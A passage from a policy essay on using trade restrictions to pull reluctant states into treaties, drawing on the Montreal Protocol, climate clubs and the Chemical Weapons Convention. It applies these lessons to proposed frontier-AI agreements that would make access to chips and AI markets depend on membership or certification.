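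The export ban at first applied only to parties that were developing countries, and later amendments extended it to all parties. But the treaty put pressure on exporters in rich countries in another way. It capped each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties. A chemical company that sold to a non-party would use up some of its own country's allowance, so it had a reason to want its customers' governments to join.

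A state that has not joined can escape the bans if the parties find that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has supplied data to show it. A party that has not accepted a later amendment counts as an outsider for the chemicals the amendment added. The bans therefore depend more on what a country does than on whether it has signed, which makes them easier to defend as a measure to protect the ozone layer.

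### How the holdouts came in

The protocol took effect in January 1989. This required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Rich countries used most of the CFCs, so the treaty could start without the developing world. According to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the parties met in London in 1990. China joined in 1991, and India and South Korea followed in 1992. By September 1997 there were 163 parties. The 24 states still outside had about 120 million people in total and did not produce or use significant amounts of the chemicals. Most were newly formed or at war.

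Countries joined slowly for a treaty with such penalties. Developed countries took an average of 4.7 years to ratify the protocol and developing countries 6.9 years, according to *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, a World Bank paper by Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023). The average developing country therefore ratified around 1994, several years after the first import ban.

South Korea is the clearest case of a country that joined at least partly to protect its exports. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of adapting far exceeded the aid it could expect. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe, and its factories cleaned components with CFCs. If the parties had barred goods made with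 CFCs, much of that trade would have been at risk.

The parties dropped the proposed ban in 1993, a year after South Korea joined, without ever imposing it. So it seems a trade threat can work as long as exporters cannot rule it out, even if it later proves impractical. The OECD lists other reasons why South Korea may have joined, including concern about the ozone layer, technical help, a ten-year delay for developing countries, and signs from multinational companies that they were abandoning CFCs anyway. It concludes that nobody can tell how much each reason mattered.

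For India and China, money mattered more than export markets. Both made clear that they would join only if richer countries helped to pay, and the London meeting created a fund for this purpose. In the OECD's account, the fund brought in these two very large countries, and the trade rules then made joining the best choice for nearly everyone else. It describes an "accelerator" in which each new party shrinks the market still open to outsiders, so the trade rules did much more to win later countries than the first reluctant ones.

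Developing countries could join and still increase their consumption of CFCs, which they did not have to freeze until 1999. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons, weighted by the harm they do, rose by 15% in South Korea, 95% in China and 193% in India, as the treaty allowed. The trade rules helped bring in countries whose obligations were still years away, which is easier than bringing in countries that must change immediately.

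### A threat that need not be carried out

*The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) models countries that trade with one another and share a public good. In the model, a credible threat of trade sanctions against countries that stay out can sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause. Every country then joins, so no trade is restricted. If the rules forbid the threat, the countries provide less of the public good than would be best for all of them.

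The ten-state example from the previous section can be extended to show why the treaty needs both parts. As before, a state that restrains its AI development gives every state a benefit of 1 and loses 2.5 by doing so. Now suppose that trade between any two states is worth 0.4 to each, and that members and outsiders may not trade with each other. Outsiders can still trade among themselves. If *k* other states are already members, a state gets

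inside: (*k* + 1) − 2.5 + 0.4*k*

outside: *k* + 0.4(9 − *k*)

Joining therefore changes its payoff by 0.8*k* − 5.1.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | What one more state gains by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 3.6 | −5.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 5.4 | −2.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 6.6 | −1.1 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 7.2 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 2.1 |
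| 10 | 11.1 | (none) | (none) |

No state wants to join a small group, because it would lose most of its trading partners. Once seven states are in, each of the others does better by joining, and the last to join gains the most. In the earlier version, where only outsiders lost trade, the tipping point was between three and four members. Here it is between six and seven, because the ban also hurts members. Each member of a group of three would get 1.3, compared with 3.6 if the group had never formed.

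A minimum participation clause removes this danger. Suppose the agreement, including its trade ban, takes effect only when eight states have ratified it. If fewer do, those that ratified lose nothing. If exactly seven others have ratified, a state raises its payoff from 3.6 to 8.3 by joining them, and it also gains by joining if eight or nine have. Ratifying is therefore never the worse choice, whatever a state expects the others to do. If all ten states ratify, they keep all their trade.

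Members must also be willing to enforce the ban. In the example, each of the nine members loses only 0.4 by refusing to trade with a single outsider, but a government might still be tempted to ignore the ban and keep the 0.4. Parties to the ozone treaty had a reason to enforce theirs, because CFC production could have moved abroad if they had kept buying from outsiders. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the wish to prevent this made the threat credible, and that the parties never had to impose the restrictions. The second claim fits the later years better than the first ones, because many countries were still outside the treaty in January 1990, when it began requiring parties to refuse CFCs from outsiders.

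Barrett's other example is an ordinary trade dispute. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. The threat was credible because WTO rules allowed it and because the retaliation would mainly hurt the United States.

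### Climate clubs and retaliation

A ban on trade in goods linked to carbon dioxide would be hard to define, because producing almost anything emits it, whereas CFCs were a small part of world trade. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes instead that members of a climate club each set a minimum price on carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff would not depend on the carbon emitted in making each product, since its purpose is to make countries join. A tariff based on carbon content would put little pressure on some of the largest polluters. For example, the United States burns a great deal of coal for electricity but exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates.

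Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. Each region joined if it would be better off inside, counting the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage it avoided and the effect on its trade.

| Carbon price per ton of CO₂ | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All join at tariffs of about 2 to 3% or more |
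| $25 | 18% | All join at tariffs of about 2 to 3% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Tariffs of 5% or more bring over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some stay out even at 10% |

In Nordhaus's climate simulation, no region joined at any carbon price when there was no tariff on outsiders. When the simulation started with the countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and outsiders faced no penalty, the group fell apart every time.

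When the club required a carbon price of $100, many regions preferred paying the tariff to joining. At medium tariff rates, so few regions joined the $100 club that the average carbon price worldwide was lower than with the $50 club. Few joined because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the penalty for staying out does not rise with it. A large country that would choose a carbon price of $2.50 on its own has to raise it to $25 in one version of the club. In another version, it would choose $10 and has to raise it to $100.

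Nordhaus also compared joining with staying out for the United States when the price is $25 and all other high-income countries are members. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion better off joining. Of this $52.3 billion shift, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the tariff and $36.7 billion comes from imposing it on the countries that remain outside. Without the gain from imposing the tariff, joining would be worth only $7.4 billion more than staying out.

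The gain might well disappear if countries outside the club retaliated, which the model assumes they do not. Nordhaus proposes amending international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reply that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, since countries keep their tariffs low only because others do the same. In their model, allowing retaliation makes it more likely that every country prefers to stay out, whatever the others do. At best there are two stable outcomes, one where everyone joins and one where nobody does.

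Nordhaus's method also hides how hard it is to get from no members to full membership. His computer program picked groups of regions at random and let them join or leave together whenever every region in the group would benefit. In the ten-state example, such a program could take the states from zero to ten members in a single step, because each would rise from 3.6 to 11.1. Real governments would have to arrange that step among themselves, and each would need to trust that the others would join too.

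Barrett and Dannenberg studied this problem in the laboratory. A player who contributed to the public good gave up 5 and provided 2 to everyone, the same proportions as in the ten-state example. Players voted on whether to link this game to a second one about trade. In one version, a single vote was enough to make everyone play the linked game, while in the other, the link required a majority whose size was set at the tipping point. Groups tried the link less often when it required a majority, but they coordinated more reliably when they did. On balance, the majority rule left them better off, especially when trade was worth little compared with the public good.

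*The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the published version of the study, adds that a majority vote was not enough by itself, because the majority also had to be committed to what it had agreed. This supports Barrett's theoretical result, but only as far as an experiment with individuals can, because the players did not face parliaments, export industries or rivals who might prefer to see them fail.

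Differences between countries can also change the result. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modeled two groups of countries that differ in fuel use and climate damage. Depending on these differences, threatening an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the threat would have held a worldwide agreement together, but the members would not have wanted to carry it out. Payments among members sometimes solved that problem.

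Broad trade penalties may also conflict with trade law, which generally forbids import and export bans but allows some exceptions. The OECD reported that no country had brought a formal dispute over the ozone treaty's trade rules by 1997. The treaty had more members than the WTO, so few countries remained outside it to object. A club with many large outsiders could not count on avoiding disputes. Nordhaus himself warns that countries should tie climate policy to trade only if the benefits justify the danger to the trading system.

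### What the statistics can show

Since every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, researchers can study only what made some join sooner than others. Lundberg and colleagues describe the economic literature on the protocol as small and cite only one earlier study of accession, by Beron and others in 2003.

The most direct evidence on the accelerator comes from a study by Wagner. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's summary, Wagner found that early adoption of the protocol by some countries led others to adopt it because of the trade restrictions. An estimate like this has to separate the influence of earlier members from events that affected many countries at once. For example, the creation of the ozone fund in 1990 would have brought in many new members even if no country had cared about its export markets.

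Many regional trade agreements include a clause on ozone-depleting substances or on the Montreal Protocol itself. The first of these, including the North American Free Trade Agreement, took effect in 1994, and there are now 44. Lundberg and colleagues estimated how a country's trade agreements changed its chance of ratifying each of four amendments to the protocol in a given year. The ranges below come from two statistical models.

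| Amendment | Increase with each trade agreement | Further increase with each ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36 to 45% | 22 to 30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14 to 33% | 34 to 180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5 to 61% | 10 to 112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8 to 48% | 16 to 77% |

These increases are relative, so if a country had a 10% chance of ratifying the London amendment in some year, one more trade agreement would raise it to about 14%. Even agreements without an ozone clause were associated with faster ratification. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that countries did not want to risk their new trade, since a country that had not ratified an amendment counted as an outsider for the chemicals the amendment covered.

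The ranges are wide, and for the later amendments the two models' estimates differ by a factor of about five to twelve. Governments also choose their trade agreements, and one that is opening its economy may ratify treaties of all kinds more quickly. Some of the apparent effect of trade would then be due to a broader change of policy. The model that Lundberg and colleagues prefer accounts for lasting differences between countries and for events that affect all countries in the same year, but not for a new government that favors both trade and treaties. They also left out the original protocol, because most countries had joined it before the first ozone clauses existed. Their results therefore support the view that trade ties speed up ratification, but cannot show why South Korea or India joined in 1992.

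The slow ratification of the amendments also shows that the pressure was limited. In September 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London amendment and 72 the Copenhagen amendment, although the trade bans for both were already in effect. Developing countries took almost eight years on average to ratify each amendment. Some may have been slow because they traded too little in the chemicals concerned for a ban to matter to them.

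### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Trade limits can also lead companies to press their own government to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sorts the chemicals that can be used to make weapons by how much peaceful use they have. Its parties may not trade the most dangerous ones with non-parties. They had to stop trading a second group, chemicals with some commercial use, with non-parties in April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. They can still export chemicals that industry makes in large quantities to a non-party if the importing government certifies that the use is peaceful.

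When the Chemical Weapons Convention came before the US Senate in 1997, the main association of American chemical manufacturers lobbied for it. The association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect. The Clinton administration and senior military figures also supported it, and the United States gave up little by joining because it had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons.

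Limits on chemical trade have not persuaded every government to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not become parties, and their decisions have more to do with security than with chemical sales. Trade rules can also fail because they allow exceptions. The Basel Convention bars its parties from trading hazardous waste with non-parties, but it lets them make separate agreements with those countries. The United States has used such agreements and has never ratified the convention.

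### Was ozone an easy case?

The usual objection is that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it required little of its parties. Substitutes for CFCs turned out to be cheap, and most parties had good reason to protect the ozone layer anyway. If so, the trade rules may have had only a small effect.

Barrett accepts much of this. He calls the starting conditions unusually favorable because ozone loss harms every country, largely through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly inexpensive. The companies that made CFCs were also in the best position to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. The United States had already unilaterally banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

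But the costs did not look low in advance. In 1987 American goods and services involving CFCs were worth $28 billion a year, and equipment worth more than $128 billion relied on them. According to the OECD, industries uniformly argued that there were no acceptable alternatives. DuPont, the largest American producer, was more hopeful and announced in 1986 that it could have substitutes on the market within about five years, given the right incentives. The treaty provided those incentives, and some manufacturers saved money once they had to look for other methods. The electronics company Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. The low cost of substitutes was therefore partly a result of the treaty.

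Giving up CFCs remained expensive enough for some users to encourage smuggling. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still wanted CFCs after rich countries had stopped making them, and smugglers supplied an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s. Governments have to enforce an outright trade ban even when substitutes exist.

The claim that the treaty served its parties anyway fits the rich countries best. They used most of the chemicals, had large populations at risk of skin cancer, and negotiated the treaty before its trade rules had affected any outsider. The claim fits the holdouts less well, because India and China refused to join without money and South Korea expected to pay much more to adapt than it would receive. These were the countries that the trade rules and the fund had to bring in, and they joined within about two years of the London meeting.

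But the objection holds for commitments that impose a heavy burden. In the ten-state example, the last outsider gains 1 from its own restraint and 3.6 in trade by joining. It joins if the burden of restraint is 2.5, but if the burden is more than 4.6, it stays out even when all nine others are members and it has nobody left to trade with. Nordhaus found the same pattern when he raised the carbon price to $100. A trade penalty can outweigh a moderate burden, and the ozone treaty never imposed a large one on a reluctant country.

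The threat of trade restrictions would probably sway some countries more than others to join an agreement on frontier AI. Most countries have no frontier developer, so a limit on training the most capable models would require them to give up little now, and a modest threat to their trade might be enough to bring them in. The United States and China would give up something they may regard as decisive for their security. The refusals to join the Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better guide to how they would respond than South Korea's decision to protect its electronics exports.

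## Making access to chips and AI markets depend on membership

Parties to an AI agreement could put trade pressure on outsiders by refusing to sell them chips, chipmaking machines, and cloud computing, or by refusing to buy their AI services and products that contain them. A small agreement can restrict sales if it includes the right suppliers, but refusing to buy requires the participation of many of an outsider's customers.

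The idea has some support in both China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, suggested making access to markets conditional on meeting global standards.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines the two methods in a scheme called jurisdictional certification. A new body, the International AI Organization, would judge whether a country's regulation of civilian AI meets agreed minimum standards. It would certify only countries and leave each government to supervise companies. The scheme would not cover military or intelligence systems.

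In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack explain how a few major states could start such a regime by setting up an organization and agreeing on standards and on how to certify countries. One standard requires a certified state to ban imports of goods that integrate AI systems from uncertified countries. Another could require it to stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialized chips, to those countries. To be certified, a state would therefore have to restrict AI-related trade with uncertified countries as well as regulate its own companies.

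Certified states' duty to close their markets to outsiders gives the next state a reason to join. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $10 billion a year abroad, and meeting the standards would cost them $3 billion a year. While certified states buy 20% of these exports, staying out costs $2 billion a year, so the country stays out. If a state that buys another 15% becomes certified, staying out costs $3.5 billion and joining is cheaper. Once the country joins, it closes its own market to the remaining outsiders, which raises their losses too.

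The pressure can also spread through supply chains. If a phone maker in a third country built an uncertified country's AI into its phones, it would lose its sales in certified markets. It would have a reason to switch AI suppliers even if its own government never joined.

Trager and colleagues borrow from aviation, among other fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how governments oversee aviation, according to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Enforcement is up to individual countries. The FAA rates foreign countries against ICAO's standards rather than assessing individual airlines, according to the travel information site Tripprep. In 2020, the FAA downgraded Pakistan after it emerged that hundreds of Pakistani commercial pilots had faked licenses. Airfreight.news reported that this effectively blocked every Pakistani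 carrier from adding flights to the United States. Even an airline whose pilots all had genuine licenses would have suffered, so it had a reason to want a better regulator at home.

The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, monitor countries' regulations. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that such bodies sometimes also check whether governments enforce those regulations. It adds that countries may need help to meet AI standards if future rules limit access to powerful AI where governance is inadequate.

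Governments can restrict market access more easily in aviation than in AI. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a scheduled airline needs permission from the country it flies to, and the government can withhold it. AI services cross borders over the internet without needing such permission.

Aviation also shows how certification can become a bargaining tool. In early 2026 President Trump threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian planes in a dispute over the certification of American Gulfstream jets, according to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Backs Trump's Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026). A country gains less from certification if a large buyer might threaten its exports anyway. An international certifier would reduce this problem, but each state could still restrict imports.

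### What an import ban can reach

A government can block a foreign chatbot or coding tool that its companies pay for by subscription, because the seller has to bill its customers. Other uses of AI can't be seen in the finished product. Inspectors could not tell a car part designed with an uncertified model from any other car part, so they would have to rely on manufacturers' declarations and records. The parties to the ozone treaty had much the same problem with goods made with CFCs, and dropped their planned ban on them.

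Open-weight models are even harder to keep out. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download them. A company in a certified country can then run a foreign model on its own computers without buying anything from abroad. The developer also has less to lose from a ban, since it earns nothing from the download itself.

An import ban hurts countries that sell a lot of AI abroad, above all the United States and China. Most countries sell little and would mainly notice the effect on their manufacturers. MIRI values import bans because they protect members' companies from competitors outside the agreement. Those competitors could save money by neglecting safety and undercut the members' companies, which would then lobby their governments against joining. A ban could therefore help hold a coalition together even if it persuaded no outsider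 to join.

### Three plans for withholding chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes making chip exports depend on certification. An international AI agency would develop safeguards and monitor whether states follow them. Parties to a separate Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state found not to comply. A state that later met the standard could buy them again.

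The rule is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the nuclear material and equipment that countries can export to states without international safeguards. Belfield wants the rule to stay narrow. It covers less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and stop outsiders from undermining either commitment. Export controls could cover chips, large amounts of cloud computing, and the weights of high-risk models. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to all three. O'Keefe also wants procedures to restrain powerful members from acting alone.

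MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes much further. Only parties would have the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties would normally allow sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to non-parties. Even a party could buy chipmaking machines only if the United States and China both agreed, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

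The draft also requires permission before anyone sells ordinary advanced chips to a non-party. It counts a chip as advanced if it is made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes the processors in nearly every modern phone and laptop. Belfield's rule would not restrict these sales.

Non-parties could still rent AI chips in the parties' data centers, where monitors would check how the chips were used. The draft's commentary mentions cutting off this access, and access to AI models, as a further option.

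If a state or company tries to build superintelligence, the draft provides for a series of stronger measures. Parties would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military action. A party that used force would have to publish its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

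| Proposal | What outsiders lose | China's position | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Markets for goods containing their AI, possibly also chips | Could seek certification | Trade bans |
| Belfield | Large purchases of the most advanced AI chips | Probably outside | Refusal to sell chips |
| O'Keefe | Chips, large-scale cloud computing, weights of high-risk models | Left open | Loss of access to AI hardware and software |
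| MIRI | AI chips, chipmaking machines, sales of AI services, possibly cloud computing | Founding member | Military force |

MIRI accepts more coercion because it believes that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so it would consider an agreement a failure if even one dangerous country stayed out. The draft cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning because India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left it and built them despite sanctions.

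But the use of force weakens the claim that states are free to stay out. The draft presumes that any unauthorized AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a non-party that trained a model with more than 10²⁴ operations could be attacked for exceeding a limit it never accepted. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks. Lawyers who accept pre-emptive action usually require the attack to be imminent, and a long training run fits that requirement poorly. The Vienna Convention also voids any treaty that a state accepted under an unlawful threat of force, so a signature obtained through such a threat could be invalid.

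MIRI replies that states already act this way, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. It also argues that written conditions make abuse less likely. The conditions might restrain the parties, but a government outside the agreement would mainly see the threat.

### Who can still get chips

All three plans depend on AI chips having few suppliers. According to Belfield, each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. O'Keefe says the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the whole chip supply chain.

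The most important link in the chip supply chain is in Taiwan, which China claims and most states do not recognize, so Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty led by Beijing and Washington as an ordinary party. MIRI's draft suggests copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but international inspectors visit the plants under a three-way agreement with the United States.

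China has chips of its own, but far fewer. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing capacity to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick.

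Denying chips to non-members would work best if China, the hardest state to persuade, had already joined. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close partners were all parties, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the most advanced AI chips. Without China, the agreement would leave out the only country with a serious chance of replacing the missing suppliers, and Chinese companies could eventually sell chips to states the parties had refused to supply. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* therefore recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded.

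Outsiders can also smuggle chips. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small in scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called on the United States to do more to stop smuggling to China, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended stronger enforcement of export controls. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique identity, recording its owners in a registry and auditing chips at random.

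Smugglers can supply a small laboratory more easily than a frontier developer. According to MIRI's draft, intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with around 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, but may have great difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, slightly less computation than was used to train some near-frontier models that year.

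Outsiders can rent chips over the internet, which leaves customs officers no shipment to stop. But the owner keeps the chips and can end the rental at any time, whereas a seller can't take back chips it has shipped. It is hard to know who the customer is, as Anthropic found when it could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. A rule that shuts out whole countries would be simpler to apply, but customers in those countries could rent through companies in member states.

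Open-weight models are the largest gap in this approach. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026, in ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and the best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its weights, had 1,424. This difference means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. These votes measure which answers people like and may miss large differences in difficult or dangerous work. Stanford HAI also found that the gap between open-weight and other models had reopened in 2025.

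A state without a large data center can't train a frontier model or serve millions of users, but it can still have capable AI by running models whose weights are already public. Export rules can't recall those weights. MIRI's draft instead limits further training of old models to 10²³ operations.

### Aging chips and cheaper AI

Belfield argues that a state can't protect itself by stockpiling chips, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. MIRI adds that chips wear out. Suppose an outsider has 100,000 advanced chips when sales stop, and loses 20% of those remaining each year. After five years it has

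100,000 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 33,000.

The 20% is an illustrative assumption. In the meantime, though, AI is becoming cheaper to run. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives an example from a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents.

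Multiplying the two rates assumes that a 13-fold fall in cost lets each chip do 13 times as much. On that assumption, the outsider's smaller stock would do ten times as much after one year as the full stock did at the start, and the outsider would have to lose 92% of its chips every year to keep its total output from growing.

That calculation exaggerates the outsider's gains. Prices fall partly because newer chips are better, and the outsider can't buy those. They also fall when competition reduces profit margins, which doesn't help a state do more with chips it already owns. And the 13-fold figure is for running models, while the main concern is usually training them. For training, MIRI's draft cites a slower trend, in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year.

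| Years after sales stop | Chips left | Training capacity, if methods improve 3-fold a year | Running capacity, if the whole 13-fold fall applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 3 | 51,200 | 14 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 80 | 122,000 |

The last column is not a forecast. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the Epoch AI report found that costs fall 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reaches a score, but only 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. Developers may also train models specifically for the tests. Estimates for single benchmarks also differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found costs fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another.

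Even the slower trend outpaces the loss of chips. With a threefold improvement each year, the outsider would have to lose two thirds of its chips annually to stay at the same level. Refusing to sell chips to a state can delay it from reaching a fixed level of capability, but the gradual loss of its existing chips won't be enough to keep it below that level.

The leaders also benefit from better methods and keep buying hardware, so the comparison does not show that the outsider catches up with them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A state with 33,000 old chips might match today's models cheaply in 2031 and still be far behind the leaders.

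Chip denial therefore suits Belfield's purpose better than MIRI's. A government that wants its companies to compete at the frontier needs new chips every year, so it has a lasting reason to comply. MIRI needs to keep every outsider below a fixed level of danger, so its draft also restricts AI research and allows force. A worldwide halt would also affect how well chip denial works. Methods would improve more slowly, but old chips would stay useful for longer if nobody were building much better systems with new ones.

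### Trade law

If a country outside the agreement belongs to the WTO, parties that refuse to trade with it would probably need to rely on an exception to WTO rules. Those rules generally prohibit import and export bans on goods, and they require members to treat one another equally. For services such as cloud computing, a country's obligations depend largely on what it has promised.

One group of exceptions to WTO trade rules covers measures to protect human life or conserve natural resources. In the closest precedent, the United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim but ruled that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, because it had insisted that other countries use essentially its own methods and had negotiated seriously with only some of those affected. In 2001 they upheld a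 revised version that accepted other programs if they were comparably effective.

An AI certificate would probably be easier to defend on the same terms if any country could earn it by regulating AI effectively in its own way. Trager and colleagues' scheme also requires certified states to boycott uncertified ones, so a country with excellent AI regulation could lose its certificate just for buying from an uncertified neighbor.

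WTO members may also take action they consider necessary for their essential security, for example on goods for military use or during an emergency in international relations. Governments have claimed that they alone can decide when this applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defense of tariffs on steel and aluminum, but the United States appealed to a body that had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so the 2022 rulings had no legal effect.

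Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop a determined group of major powers. It matters more to the smaller states they want to recruit, which depend on the trading system and may not want to help break its rules. The legal risk also shrinks as outsiders join, as it did with the ozone treaty.

### The states that would be shut out

Belfield expects critics to object, as they do to the nuclear treaty, that the agreement divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, for example, buy many advanced chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when Belfield wrote. The objection is stronger for chips than for highly enriched uranium because, as O'Keefe points out, AI has far more harmless uses, so a country that can't buy chips loses much more.

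Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict access worldwide, and that under a chip agreement states would at least know what they must do to have the restrictions lifted. This reply is weaker if the conditions are unfair. CNAS, for example, recommends that the United States help build data centers in the Gulf, with safeguards to ensure that Gulf states do not overtake the United States in computing. Under a condition like that, a government could meet every safety standard and still be denied access.

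Under MIRI's draft, the leading powers would accept the same limits on training as everyone else, which the nuclear treaty does not require of the five powers it recognizes. But the United States and China would have much more control than other members. Until other states joined their council, the two could amend the agreement without any other party's consent. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve in writing each training run above 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. A university in Kenya could need permission from both Washington and Beijing for a fairly modest project. MIRI defends this arrangement on the grounds that a small council can act quickly.

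A poor country might fail certification because it can't afford a competent regulator, even if nobody there is building anything dangerous. Sponsors could offer a simpler certificate to countries without large data centers and require the full inspection only of countries that want to buy chips in bulk.

### Whether suppliers will keep refusing

Carrying out a threat to withhold chips costs money. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that overly strict controls would shut American companies out of major markets, worsen the trade balance and probably slow AI development. It preferred to sort countries into tiers and use chips as leverage for deals with undecided states. A country outside an agreement has less reason to join if it expects such a deal, especially if it expects the next American president to change the rules.

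Chipmakers could also lobby against an AI agreement. American chemical manufacturers lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their sales, but chipmakers in the founding states would lose sales because their countries had joined.

Belfield replies that supplier states have their own reasons not to sell chips to a country that ignores safety. Such a country could endanger them and undercut their companies. The suppliers also depend on one another, so one that sold chipmaking machines anyway could lose the foreign parts and software it needs to build them.

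AI chips are also scarce. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. If an outsider offers $10 billion for chips that other customers also want, the seller can refuse and lose little. If supply catches up, the same refusal could cost the seller most of the $10 billion. Governments will therefore find it much easier to agree on a rule against selling to outsiders during the shortage than afterward.

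## Offering benefits and easier terms to new members

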